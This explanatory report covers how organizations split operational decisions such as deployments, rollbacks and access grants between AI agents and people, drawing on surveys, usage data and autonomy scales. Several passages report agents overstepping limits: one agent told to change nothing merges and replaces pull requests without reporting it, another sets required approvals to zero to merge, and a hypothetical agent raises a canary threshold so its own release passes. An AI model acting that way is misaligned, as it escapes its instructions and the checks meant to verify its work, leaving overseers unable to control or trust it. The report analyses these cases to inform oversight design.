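# Which operational decisions organizations delegate to AI agents and which they keep for people

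## What it means to hand an operational decision to an agent

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running commands or calling another system's interface. Organizations that run software now give agents work that engineers used to do, such as finding out why a service is slow, writing a fix or restarting a server. Some of that work involves operational decisions, which are choices that change a running software system, its data or the rules for changing them. Correcting a line of code on a laptop does not change the running system, so the operational decision is whether to release the correction to customers.

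Software teams had routines for deciding who may make these choices, and when, long before agents arrived. This report describes those routines first because agents are now involved at almost every point in them.

### One change, from request to live system

Suppose customers complain that an online shop charges the wrong delivery fee. An engineer corrects the calculation in a copy of the shop's code and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the correction to the shared code, with every changed line shown. Automated tests run on the change, and then a colleague reviews it. Google says its own reviews involve three approvals: another engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims, an owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there, and someone qualified in the programming language checks the style. One person often gives all three. The author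 can then merge the change into the main version of the code.

Customers still see the old fee until deployment puts the new version into production, the live system that they use. Careful teams do this in portions. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the usual method, called a canary. The new version serves a small part of the traffic for a limited time, while monitoring software compares its error rate with the old version's. If the new version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, the shop as a whole fails about 1%. If the error rates differ too much, the pipeline (the automation that carries a change to production) can stop and roll back to the previous version. According to Hilton's *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (2017), most of Google's incidents start with a push of new software or configuration, and its reliability engineers now assume that any release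 may contain a bug.

*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes a change's whole route as a series of gates, each adding evidence that the change is safe to run. An organization can let an agent decide at one gate and keep the decision at the next for people. The gates differ a good deal in what they protect.

Who authorizes an operation also depends on the kind of operation. The team that runs a service traditionally authorizes its deployments, or a release manager does in a larger firm. A database migration changes the structure in which a system stores its data, say by splitting an address field into street and city. A database administrator or the team that owns the data normally approves it, because rolling back the code does not restore the data's old structure. A deletion removes data or the resources that hold it. The data's owner makes that decision, sometimes with a lawyer involved.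 A change of access rights alters which people or programs can read or change a system. Administrators make these changes, and often only senior ones can. In Microsoft's cloud service Azure, for example, only people with the role of Owner or User Access Administrator can make some assignments.

To meet SOC 2, an audit standard that business customers often ask of software suppliers, companies must control how they authorize, test and carry out changes. Manji (2026) points out in *Who Approved This?* that the standard does not require review by a second person, but Manji's own company chose to offer such a review as its evidence.

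### Doing, reviewing, authorizing, answering

Fixing a delivery fee involves correcting it, reviewing the correction, authorizing its release, and answering for it if the fee is wrong again. In a small firm one person may do all four jobs, which is perhaps why everyday speech doesn't distinguish them, but handing work to an agent separates them.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare practice that runs on a platform built through coding agents. Its operator, who had no formal training in software engineering, had one agent write the code and separate agents do much of the reviewing. She kept the authority to release changes, each of which had to pass through staging and receive her approval before it reached production.

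GitHub, a code-hosting platform, has separate settings for reviewing and authorizing code changes. Its agent Copilot now ends every code review with an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains that this assessment does not count toward a merge by default. An administrator can let Copilot submit approvals that do count, and choose which files they count for.

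In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung (2026) traced 29,585 pull requests made with five coding tools. With some of the tools, agents started at least 96% of the work, yet people almost always held the authority to merge. However, such logs record only who performed a merge, and that person may not have made the decision.

Manji, technical lead of the London startup Bashi AI, directed many agents at once, and they worked through Manji's own GitHub account. During 2.7 weeks in autumn 2026, when the team required someone other than the author to approve each change, agents used that account to approve 86 pull requests. Manji had made some of these decisions and left the others to reviewing agents. GitHub attributes all 86 approvals to Manji. Saved transcripts show which agent submitted an approval or carried out a merge, but no source records who made each decision.

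Accountability for the work is the hardest thing to delegate to an agent. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, a set of rules for contributors to the operating system's core, forbids agents to add the line that certifies a contribution's legal origin. A human submitter must add it and take full responsibility for the contribution. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) make the general point in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegation involves assigning authority and responsibility as well as splitting up a task, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome. Switching off an agent does nothing for a customer with a grievance, so a person or the company ends up accountable, whether or not anyone planned it.

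### Permission without approval, and the reverse

Permission determines what an agent is able to access and change. Approval is consent to a particular action before it runs, given by a person or an automated reviewer (a model or rule set that stands in for a person). Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in systems on Azure, has separate settings for permission and approval, and it needs both to act.

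Suppose a live web application is running short of memory and the agent's account has the right to restart it. In review mode, the agent proposes the restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and waits for an administrator to press Approve or Deny, because it has permission but not approval. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes the reverse case, in which an incident triggers an agent that may act without asking, but its account can only read. The autonomous agent must then ask an administrator to lend it their rights for that one operation, and wait for a response before it can make the repair.

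In both of these examples, software restricts what the agent can do. When the only restriction is an instruction, the agent's permissions tend to determine what it does. On 19 August 2026, one of Manji's agents was told to do research, report back and change nothing, but its account still had permission to make changes. It merged two pull requests and replaced a third with a new one. The team found out from a routine query, not from the agent's report.

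Approval in this sense is only one form of oversight. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) distinguish consent before an action from review after it, and from designs in which the agent runs freely until a risk signal makes it stop and ask. A later review may catch a bad restart, but only after the service has gone down.

### Acting within the rules and changing them

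*From Assistance to Agency* (Barnes, Ghaleb and Hassan, 2026) defines authority transfer as the handover of operational decisions from human-controlled pipelines to agent systems, within stated limits and with some means of recourse. The paper distinguishes two kinds of authority. Data-plane authority covers localized interventions in one run of a pipeline, such as writing a patch or rerunning a test. Control-plane authority covers changes to the pipeline's own rules: its configuration, deployment policies, approval requirements and rollback thresholds. The terms come from computer networking, where the data plane forwards traffic and the control plane sets the routes. Barnes and colleagues found no publicly documented system that hands over control-plane authority without human approval.

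The distinction is easy to apply at the extremes. A harder case is an agent that raises an error threshold so that its own release passes. Say the shop's pipeline rolls back any release whose canary fails more than 1% of requests. An agent writes the delivery-fee fix, and its canary fails 1.4% of requests. The agent investigates and concludes that an unreliable outside service caused the failures. It then raises the threshold to 2% and reruns the canary, and the release passes.

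This could reasonably be called data-plane work, since the agent changed one number, during one run, to get one patch out. Such limits also need adjusting. Google warns that overly strict limits cause good releases to be rejected, and it advises teams to reconsider them regularly as the service changes. Spinnaker is a deployment tool that scores each canary, and its *Best practices for configuring canary* suggests starting with a pass mark of 95 and tells teams to experiment.

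Barnes and colleagues disagree, arguing that an agent that modifies a deployment threshold is intervening in how developers, reviewers and release managers share control over what gets released. The most obvious reason to agree with them is that the 2% threshold stays in place after the fix, so it will also apply to other people's releases.

The distinction should rest on what the agent changes, however briefly the change lasts. If the agent restores the limit afterwards, nothing outlives the run, and the definition as worded makes the act look local. Something close to this happened at Bashi AI on 29 September. As a deliberate exception to the review rule, an agent ran a script that set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the number ten seconds later. The agent had still altered the standard that was about to be applied to the change. In *Co-Modifying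 Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, a study of 26,999 pull requests, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) call this circular verification: when a change alters the workflow that checks it, a passing check gives no independent assurance. The shop's agent may be right about the outside service, and it can say so and propose 2%, but someone with no stake in the release can make the decision.

An agent can also approve a small exception to a rule after refusing a larger one. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model Claude Opus 5.5 acted as reviewer under instructions that forbade changes to tests. It refused to let a release owner disable a test, but then approved a pull request that disabled only the failing line in that test. The stakes were low because the line was faulty and disabling it would not have harmed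 users.

Some decisions on the data plane can also cause harm, so knowing a decision's plane is not enough to judge how much can go wrong. Even running tests can carry risk. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that the automated workflows on Copilot's pull requests wait by default for a person to start them, because such workflows may have access to secrets and access tokens.

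### Properties for sorting decisions

Reversibility is the property people usually think of first. An action is reversible if someone can undo its effects fully, in acceptable time and at acceptable cost. Tomašev and colleagues classify deleting a database, executing a financial trade, and sending an email to an outsider as irreversible.

Blast radius is the range of systems, data and people that one wrong action can affect. In a canary release, the team first sends the new version to a share of traffic it chooses, such as 5%, which confines the damage from a bad release to that share.

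Operational decisions also differ in how long an error takes to show. Failed requests appear quickly, but Google notes that performance defects typically appear only under heavy load, so a release at a quiet hour can look fine until traffic picks up in the evening. Being able to undo an action easily helps little if nobody notices for a month that it needs undoing.

The last property is whether software can check that the result is correct. Tomašev and colleagues call this verifiability and include it, along with reversibility, among the characteristics that should determine how much oversight a task gets. These checks can be wrong. On the healthcare platform that Ferris and Bonilla studied, several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. Another monitor classified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly triggered an automated repair,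 which disrupted operations.

The entries below are judgments about a typical system, and local details can move any of them.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Blast radius | How soon an error shows | Can software check the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading logs | Nothing to undo, unless the logs expose secrets or personal data | Small | At once for a failed query, perhaps never for a leak | Yes |
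| Restarting a service | The service comes back, but work in memory is lost | One service and whatever depends on it | Seconds to minutes | Largely: the service responds or it does not |
| Deploying a patch | Usually, by rollback, unless the patch has altered data | All users, or a few with a canary | Minutes to days | Partly, by tests and canary comparison |
| Dropping a database column | Only from a backup, with the loss of later entries | Every program and report that uses the column | At once, or when a monthly report next runs | That the column is gone, yes; that nobody needed it, no |
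| Granting administrator rights | The grant, in seconds; what the holder did with it, perhaps never | Everything the role can reach | Often only after misuse | That the grant exists, yes; that it was wise, no |

The threshold edit from the shop would be hard to place in this table. Anyone can reverse it in a moment, so it looks as mild as a restart, but its blast radius includes every release that passes while the edit is in effect. Control-plane decisions are often similarly easy to reverse but broad in effect, as is granting administrator rights.

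Products may not sort actions this finely. Microsoft divides Azure SRE Agent's commands into read commands and write commands. Read commands run immediately. Restarting an application and assigning a role are both write commands, so both need approval in review mode and run without it in autonomous mode. An organization that wants its agent to restart services freely but never grant access has to enforce that distinction elsewhere, mainly through the permissions of the agent's account.

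## How much organizations have delegated so far

Nobody keeps a register of the operational decisions that organizations have delegated to AI agents, so the evidence comes from accounts of use and from stated policy. Teams have described how their agents run, and an AI company has examined about a million of its customers' agent actions. This evidence suggests that agents work in short stretches, usually with a person involved at some point. Stated policy comes mostly from surveys in which executives say what they allow or would allow, and the results vary far more widely. In one survey, 6% of companies fully trust agents with their core processes, while in another, 98% of leaders would let agents make changes to production on their own under certain conditions.

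### What teams report about their own agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account from teams that run agents. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Many of the 306 had nothing in use yet, so the main survey figures cover only the 86 who described a system in production or in a pilot. "Deployed" therefore includes pilots, and six of the 20 interviewed teams were also at the pilot stage.

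Of the deployed agents, 68% run for at most ten steps (elsewhere the paper says fewer than ten) before a person intervenes, and 47% run for fewer than five. The step count measures how long an agent works unattended, but not what it is allowed to do. For example, reading nine log files and restarting nine servers both count as nine steps.

In 16 of the 20 cases covered by the interviews, the team kept control by setting the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, for example, helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. The agent decides how to do each task, but the team chose the tasks and their order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and only in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) with rigorous automated checks.

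Teams also limited agents' permissions. Some agents had read-only access, including one that writes bug reports for reliability engineers, and another had the same access rights as the person using it. Pan and colleagues conclude that teams deliberately give up some capability to gain control, because reliability is still their main problem.

In the paper, 74% of respondents reported human evaluation, meaning that experts, operators or users check the agent's output for correctness. These checks may happen during development or after the agent has acted, so the figure covers much more than approval. Respondents could name more than one evaluation method, and 52% named a model that grades the output.

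These percentages come from few people. Sixty answered the question about steps, so 68% means about 41 of them. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Only 31 people answered the question about human evaluation, so its margin would be about 15 points. The sample was also not random, because Pan and colleagues started with teams in their own professional network and worked outwards, and advertised the survey through Berkeley events and social networks. They advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

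Many of the systems also have nothing to do with running software. The respondents' agents served 26 fields, most often technology, finance and corporate services. Some of the authors work for IBM or the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and Amazon, Google and other companies that sell AI services helped fund the work. Those companies do not obviously benefit from a finding that customers restrict their agents.

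The date of the interviews may matter most. The teams were using models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) already mentions systems of several agents that operate on their own for hours. The ten-step figure is therefore more likely to understate current practice than to overstate it.

### A million tool calls

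Anthropic studied what agents do by examining usage data rather than surveying users. It took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which customers' software uses to access its Claude models. A tool call is one use of a tool by an agent, such as running a command or editing a file. Anthropic then used Claude to classify each call from its context and estimate, among other things, how risky the action was and whether a person was involved.

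By these estimates, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

Anthropic also grouped similar calls and gave each group average scores for risk and autonomy, on scales from 1 to 10. It notes that the scores are only good for comparing groups with each other. Of the two listed groups that concern software operations, automated checks of system health scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Deploying fixes to production web applications scored 4.8 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk, which put it among the riskiest groups on the list. So agents seem to monitor systems largely alone and to deploy under closer direction.

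People were less involved in more complex tasks. On the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, 87% of calls had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. It also suspects that complex tasks come disproportionately from experienced users, who auto-approve more often.

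The figures show that people become less involved as tasks get longer and more difficult, but they do not show whether the same happens as the stakes rise. A complex task is not necessarily dangerous. An agent can write a compiler, which is very complex, without touching any live system, whereas one short command can delete a column from a live database.

#### Estimates by a model, counted by the call

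Claude assigned all of these labels because privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data. In the manual checks the researchers could make, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, a transcript can contain a user's message because the agent is moderating that message, not taking instructions from it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

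The 73% is an upper bound on the human involvement visible in the transcripts, but an organization may have other oversight, since its staff may review an agent's work where Anthropic cannot see it. Anthropic also cannot tell a real action from a test, and it believes that many of the most alarming calls in the sample, such as apparent thefts of data, were security evaluations.

The unit counted matters at least as much. Suppose ten companies run one agent each. One company's coding agent makes 1,000 calls a day while an engineer watches, and the other nine agents make ten calls each with nobody watching. A sample of calls would show a person involved 92% of the time, although nine of the ten companies left their agents unsupervised. Anthropic's sample is skewed in this way, because software work generates long runs of calls and accounts for nearly half of the total. Pan and colleagues counted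 systems, so neither set of percentages can be used to confirm or contradict the other.

Anthropic has an interest in the result because it earns more when agents do more. In the same publication, it also argues against rules that would make people approve every action. But most of the reasons given here for doubting its figures come from its own notes.

#### What 0.8% means for one busy agent

An agent that makes 1,000 calls a day, 0.8% of them irreversible, takes eight irreversible actions a day, or about 2,900 a year. If 1% of those actions were mistakes (a rate chosen only for illustration), then roughly every 12 days the agent would make a mistake the organization could not undo.

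If people were involved in 73% of these calls, as in calls generally, about two of the eight would run with nobody involved. People may well watch irreversible actions more closely than other actions, but the 73% may also be too high.

Few agents will match the average. An agent that only reads logs takes no irreversible actions, while one that writes to customers could take hundreds a day. The calculation can still help someone set limits. A person can't properly review a thousand actions a day, but can review eight if software can pick them out before they run. That is harder than Claude's task, which was to label calls that agents had already made.

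The 0.8% may also leave out actions that are easy to reverse but broad in effect, such as granting administrator rights.

### What executives say they allow

Most of the executive surveys come from companies that sell software or services for agents. The surveys tend to find that customers want agents but need help controlling them, a finding that benefits the sponsors commercially. The answers may still be accurate, but the sponsors choose the questions.

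Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders in July 2025. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in Fortune that 6% of companies fully trust agents to run core business processes autonomously. Another 43% trust them only with limited or routine operational tasks, and 39% restrict them to supervised uses or to processes outside the core. Workato, which sells an automation platform, and Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing, sponsored the survey. The survey report recommends "enterprise orchestration", a governed layer that connects systems and data for agents, which is close to what Workato sells.

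The 6% includes only companies that say they fully trust agents to run core processes alone. Many companies would hesitate to say that about a new employee. A company could let agents restart servers overnight and still not be part of the 6%.

S&P Global's figure of 22%, by contrast, concerns decision optimization, which means using mathematical models to make business decisions within constraints such as a budget, toward a goal such as profit. Roy (2026), of S&P's 451 Research group, reports that 46% of organizations use AI for this. The 22% have a deployment that does it with minimal or no routine human involvement. A typical case would be automatically approving a small expense claim. Of the decisions Roy considers safe to automate, the closest to this report's subject is autoscaling, which adds or removes servers as demand changes. Ordinary software did that long before agents existed,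 so a company could be in the 22% without having an agent. S&P sells research rather than agent software, so it has less of a stake in the answer.

Dynatrace, which sells observability software that lets engineers see what their systems are doing, surveyed 919 leaders responsible for agents. Its report, *Autonomous operations hits an inflection point*, concludes that observability is the foundation for running agents safely. The most useful finding is that 45% of the leaders cited difficulty defining when an agent may act alone and when it needs human approval, an obstacle that Dynatrace's software cannot remove. Only slightly more (52%) cited security, privacy and compliance.

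Dynatrace also reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions, based on leaders' descriptions of their own organizations. This is close to the 74% from Pan and colleagues and the 73% from Anthropic only by coincidence, because the three figures measure different things. The 74% is a share of 31 survey respondents, and the 73% is a share of tool calls as labelled by Claude. Together, the figures don't show that people oversee about 70% of what agents do.

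#### The same people, two questions

In a survey of 200 senior leaders in the United States and Canada, 98% said they would allow AI agents to make production changes autonomously, given the right safeguards (Millares, 2026, *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds*). All of them were already exploring agents for engineering or cloud operations. The polling firm Censuswide ran the survey for Caylent, a consultancy that helps companies use Amazon's cloud.

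The 98% includes everyone except the four people who said no level of safeguards would ever be enough. That group would include both someone who would accept an autonomous restart only after security scans, automated tests and a rehearsed rollback, and someone who would accept almost anything.

Caylent also asked the same 200 people how an agent should handle an incident, and their answers were far more cautious. Campus Technology's *Agentic AI Moves from Pilot Phase to Production* reports that 30.5% wanted the agent to detect the problem and alert a person, who would then decide what to do. Another 23.5% wanted it to attempt a repair that a person could override. Only 8.5% preferred the agent to close the incident alone and have people review it afterwards. Incident response is a large part of changing production in practice, so the 8.5% is a better indicator of current attitudes than the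 98%.

Caylent also found high actual use, with 59.5% of its sample already running agents autonomously in production. That figure is made up of 36% who do so within defined guardrails and 23.5% who do so broadly across engineering and operations. But a guardrail can be an approval gate, so some of these agents may still wait for a person's approval. The sample also excluded companies with no interest in agents.

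#### Already doing it, or planning to

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on an August 2026 survey of 140 people by VentureBeat, a technology news outlet. Among respondents whose organizations deploy autonomous agents, 56% said their organizations either let agents make certain production changes based on automated evaluations alone or are building systems to allow this within a year.

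The headline figure of 56% of enterprises "trusting" agents combines those that already allow unreviewed changes with those that plan to. Of all 140 respondents, 27% already allowed such changes, and only from some low-risk agents. Another 20% were working toward it, 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable future, and 16% had no autonomous agents.

The 56% in August was down from 75% in July, while the share of agent-deploying organizations that expected to keep human review rose from 20% to 42%. Plumb notes that final purchasing decision-makers made up more of the August sample, but the figure also fell among them, from 88% to 61%, so the change in job titles does not explain the drop. But both samples were self-selected, and VentureBeat surveyed different people each time.

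Okoone's *Enterprise AI faces an evaluation gap* puts the June figure at 66% of 157 respondents. The share therefore went from 66% to 75% to 56% in three months, which makes a steady trend harder to believe. Companies seldom rewrite their deployment policies that quickly. If the 66% covers all 157 respondents, whether or not they have agents, the comparable August figure is 47% and the drop from June is larger. Companies may really have become more cautious, but it would take more months of data to tell.

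In the June survey, only 5% of respondents fully trusted the automated evaluations behind such deployments, yet 66% were letting some changes through on the basis of those evaluations or preparing to. Companies evidently permit things they do not fully trust, as they do with human staff, which is another reason not to read the Harvard survey's 6% as a measure of how much they have delegated. They also have reason for doubt, since in August, 61% of organizations that test agents before release had seen an agent or AI feature pass the tests and then cause a failure that reached customers.

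### What developers say

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, collected more than 30,000 responses for its 2026 developer survey. According to *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), developers mostly use AI to write code in areas they know (67%) and to debug (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems.

Dynatrace found that 72% of the leaders it surveyed use agents in IT operations and DevOps, the practice of developing and running software together. This figure and the 20% can both be right, because a leader can say yes if one team in the company uses an agent, while developers answer for their own work and many never touch production. The 20% also doesn't measure delegation, since it presumably includes people who paste an error message into a chatbot and then fix the fault themselves.

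The survey also included a question on trust, which 14,304 people answered. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) announces that 87% have some level of trust in AI's output, up from 31% a year earlier. The 87% is the sum of four answers:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
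| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |

Respondents who check every line AI produces still count as trusting it, so the relevant figure for delegation is the 6.6% who trust AI with important decisions. The 48% fits what teams reported in *Measuring Agents in Production*, since developers rely on AI where they can check the result.

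An earlier, smaller Stack Overflow survey came closer to asking how much authority agents have. It polled 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April 2026. *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in 2025, but 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60% block them from making unapproved system changes. The other 40% do not necessarily allow such changes, since some of them may have no agents to block.

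Stack Overflow sells verified technical knowledge to improve AI systems, so it benefits if people believe that AI needs reliable sources. Its survey sample is also not random, since Our World in Data notes that frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey. Our World in Data also notes that the question about using AI changed in 2026 from use in the development process to use in the respondent's whole role at work, so comparisons with earlier years also need care.

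DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), the latest annual report from Google's research program on software delivery, describes AI adoption as nearly universal, based on a survey that closed on 21 July 2025. That shows how many people use AI, but not what they let it decide. DORA published another report in May 2026, on return on investment. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) summarizes it as saying that AI magnifies the problems of organizations with immature platforms, unclear workflows or weak reviews.

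### One company's answers

Much of the variation in these survey results would remain even if every company had the same policy. Suppose the online shop with the wrong delivery fee lets an agent restart a stalled web server at any hour without asking and uses automated health checks to confirm that the restart worked. A person must approve every other change to production. The shop's head of engineering could honestly answer the surveys as follows.

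| Survey | Subject of the question | The shop's answer | Respondents who gave that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caylent | Would it allow autonomous production changes under specific conditions? | Yes | 98% |
| Caylent | Does it prefer agents to close incidents entirely alone? | No | 91.5% |
| Stack Overflow, April 2026 | Does it block agents from making unapproved system changes? | Yes, apart from restarts | 60% |
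| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services | What does it trust agents with? | Limited or routine operational tasks | 43% |
| VentureBeat, August 2026 | Does it already allow certain production changes without human review? | Yes, restarts | 32% of organizations that deploy autonomous agents |

A vendor could cite the first row to argue that the shop is ready for autonomy, and a sceptic could cite the second to argue the opposite. To compare itself with others, an organization needs figures on what companies already do for a particular kind of change, and it needs to know who answered. VentureBeat's 27% comes closest, but it groups all low-risk changes together and is based on 140 readers who chose to reply. On that evidence, a company that lets an agent make a few low-risk changes without review is in a sizeable minority, and many others still require approval for everything.

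## Choosing a level of autonomy

An organization that lets an agent make some changes alone but requires approval for others has to write down which changes need approval. Many of the leaders in Dynatrace's survey found this difficult, and researchers have proposed several scales to help. Each step on such a scale is an autonomy level, which sets how much an agent may do before a person must act.

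The scales measure different things, which is easiest to see with a single action. Suppose the online shop releases a new version of its checkout service at 2 p.m. Five minutes later 6% of payments are failing, against a usual 0.5%. An agent reads the error logs, finds that the failures began with the release, and concludes that the service should go back to the previous version. The shop could arrange the rollback in several ways:

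- Ask first: the agent proposes the rollback and waits until the engineer on call approves it.
- Veto window: the agent announces the rollback and carries it out after three minutes unless the engineer objects.
- Act and report: the agent rolls back at once and informs the engineer afterwards.

### Ten levels, then four functions

The oldest scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, which examined how people operate remote-controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how that changes as a computer takes over more of the control. The scale has ten levels. In its most widely cited wording, the computer gives no help at Level 1. At Levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of options, then a few, then one. At Level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at Level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it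 within a limited time. From Level 7 the computer acts by itself. It always informs the human at Level 7, informs them on request at Level 8, and decides whether to inform them at Level 9. At Level 10 it ignores the human.

Asking first is Level 5, the veto window is Level 6, and acting and reporting is Level 7. The difference between Levels 5 and 6 matters most when nobody responds. If the shop's engineer sleeps through an alert at three in the morning, the ask-first agent leaves the checkout broken, while an agent with a veto window goes ahead with the rollback. The upper levels also separate agents that report what they did from agents that might not. Nobody at Bashi AI chose Level 8 for the agent that merged two pull requests, but the team learned of the merges only by running a query.

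A single number doesn't show which part of the job the computer does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, each of which can have its own level. For the checkout, gathering means reading error rates and the release history. Analysing means concluding that the release caused the errors and not, say, the payment provider. Deciding means choosing to roll back rather than switch off one new feature, which might have been enough, and acting means running the rollback.

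Under ask-first, the agent gathers and analyses the evidence, an engineer decides whether to roll back, and the agent carries out the decision. At another organization, an engineer might find the fault, decide on a rollback and tell the agent to run it. Both organizations can truthfully report that a person approves every rollback, but under ask-first the engineer relies on the agent's account of the evidence.

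These models are more useful for recording an arrangement than for predicting how it will turn out. Replying to Kaber, another human-factors researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often differ from what happens in practice. Giving the checkout a Level 5 settles who may start a rollback, but it gives the shop little reason to expect that the engineer will notice a bad one.

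### Scales for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any point. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck, lacks a password or reaches a consequential action. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

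This scale rates the arrangement between agent and user. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is and how many tools it has. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unattended has high autonomy, though it can't do much. The user can also be another AI agent, so a system at the approver level may have no person approving anything.

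If the agent asks before acting, the shop is at Level 4, in the role of approver. An agent that acts and then reports is also at Level 4 if it must still ask before it touches a database, because Level 5 rules out any user input. At Level 4, the user can specify in advance which actions need approval. The shop could take rollbacks off that list, which would change who decides about its checkout without changing the agent's level.

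The test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning an agent's level doesn't fit well with their definition. An evaluator runs the agent without help, then adds user involvement round by round until it passes some threshold. If the shop's agent handled 48 of 50 past bad releases correctly by itself and the threshold were 95%, the test would place it at Level 5, even though the shop has set it to wait for approval. The test is useful for measuring how little help an agent needs, but it doesn't measure how much approval the shop requires.

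Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, are more explicit that their levels describe what an organization has authorized, and do not rate capability, maturity or risk. There are five, numbered from 0:

| Level | What the organization authorizes |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent finds and presents information |
| 1 | It recommends, and a person decides and acts |
| 2 | It acts, with a person's approval for each consequential action |
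| 3 | It takes a defined class of consequential actions without individual approval |
| 4 | It coordinates broader tasks under supervision |

Each action has its own level of autonomy, so one agent can operate at several levels. In the paper's fictional bank, an assistant reads a client's accounts freely but needs the client's approval for every payment. Each approval covers one exact payment, so the client must approve again if the payee changes. Likewise, an engineer who approves rolling the checkout back to version 41 has not approved rolling it back to version 40. An agent that asks first is at Level 2 here, and one that acts and then reports is at Level 3. The veto window has no level of its own, but it belongs with Level 3 because nobody has to approve explicitly.

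*HAIF* (Bara, 2026) bases the level of autonomy on the task. A team rates how well defined the task is, how easily someone can verify the result, how serious an error would be, and how well the AI has done on this type of task before. A matrix turns the ratings into a tier. In Tier 1 the AI assists a person who does the work, and in Tier 2 a person reviews everything before delivery. In Tier 3 people check a sample afterwards, and in Tier 4 they monitor limits and handle exceptions. The team can also bar AI from a task.

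A checkout rollback is well defined and easy to verify, because payments either recover or don't. If the agent has a long record of good rollbacks, its tier in the matrix depends on how the team rates the cost of an error. A medium rating puts the rollback in Tier 3, where the agent may act first, while a high rating puts it in Tier 2, where a person still reviews every rollback. Sensible people could disagree about the rating. A failed checkout affects customers at moderate cost, which fits Bara's description of medium, but it also loses money, and financial harm counts as high.

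Bara's own example shows how loosely people may apply such ratings. A hypothetical team puts a documentation update in Tier 2 and a script for migrating production data in Tier 1. For the ratings given in the example, the matrix is stricter, allowing only Tier 1 for the documentation and no AI for the script. The scale is also better suited to work that someone can hold back, such as a report, than to live rollbacks. Bara recommends that new teams check 20% of Tier 3 output. For live rollbacks, that would leave 80% unchecked, and the checks on the rest would come too late to stop them.

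The scale closest to software operations has four levels and comes from *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a research survey by Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026). At the first level, the agent is a read-only assistant. At the second it diagnoses faults, at the third it plans changes and executes a limited set of them, and at the fourth it monitors and repairs continuously within narrow limits. Each level comes with a contract that lists the tools the agent may use, the evidence it must collect, the checks it can't bypass, its rollback and audit duties, and its budgets for time, cost and risk. An agent that asks before acting belongs at the third level. One that acts and then reports belongs at the third if it handles a single incident, or the fourth if it watches the checkout all day.

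Bilal and colleagues also looked at how much autonomy real systems had. Of 13 operational systems in the research literature up to August 2026, eight could only read and diagnose. Five could propose changes or make limited ones, and none had a rollback mechanism that anyone had independently assessed. Companies may have better systems that they have not described in public. Still, the lack of independent assessment is concerning because teams rely on rollback when a change goes wrong.

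### The same rollback on each scale

| Scale | What it rates | Ask first | Veto window | Act and report | Blast radius and pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Division of control between person and computer | 5 | 6 | 7 | Neither |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | 4 | Unclear | 4 or 5 | Neither |
| Cuneo and colleagues | Authorized independence for each action | 2 | 3 | 3 | In a separate document, not in the level |
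| Bara | The task, and the AI's record on it | Tier 2 | Unclear | Tier 3 or 4 | Cost of an error, but not pace |
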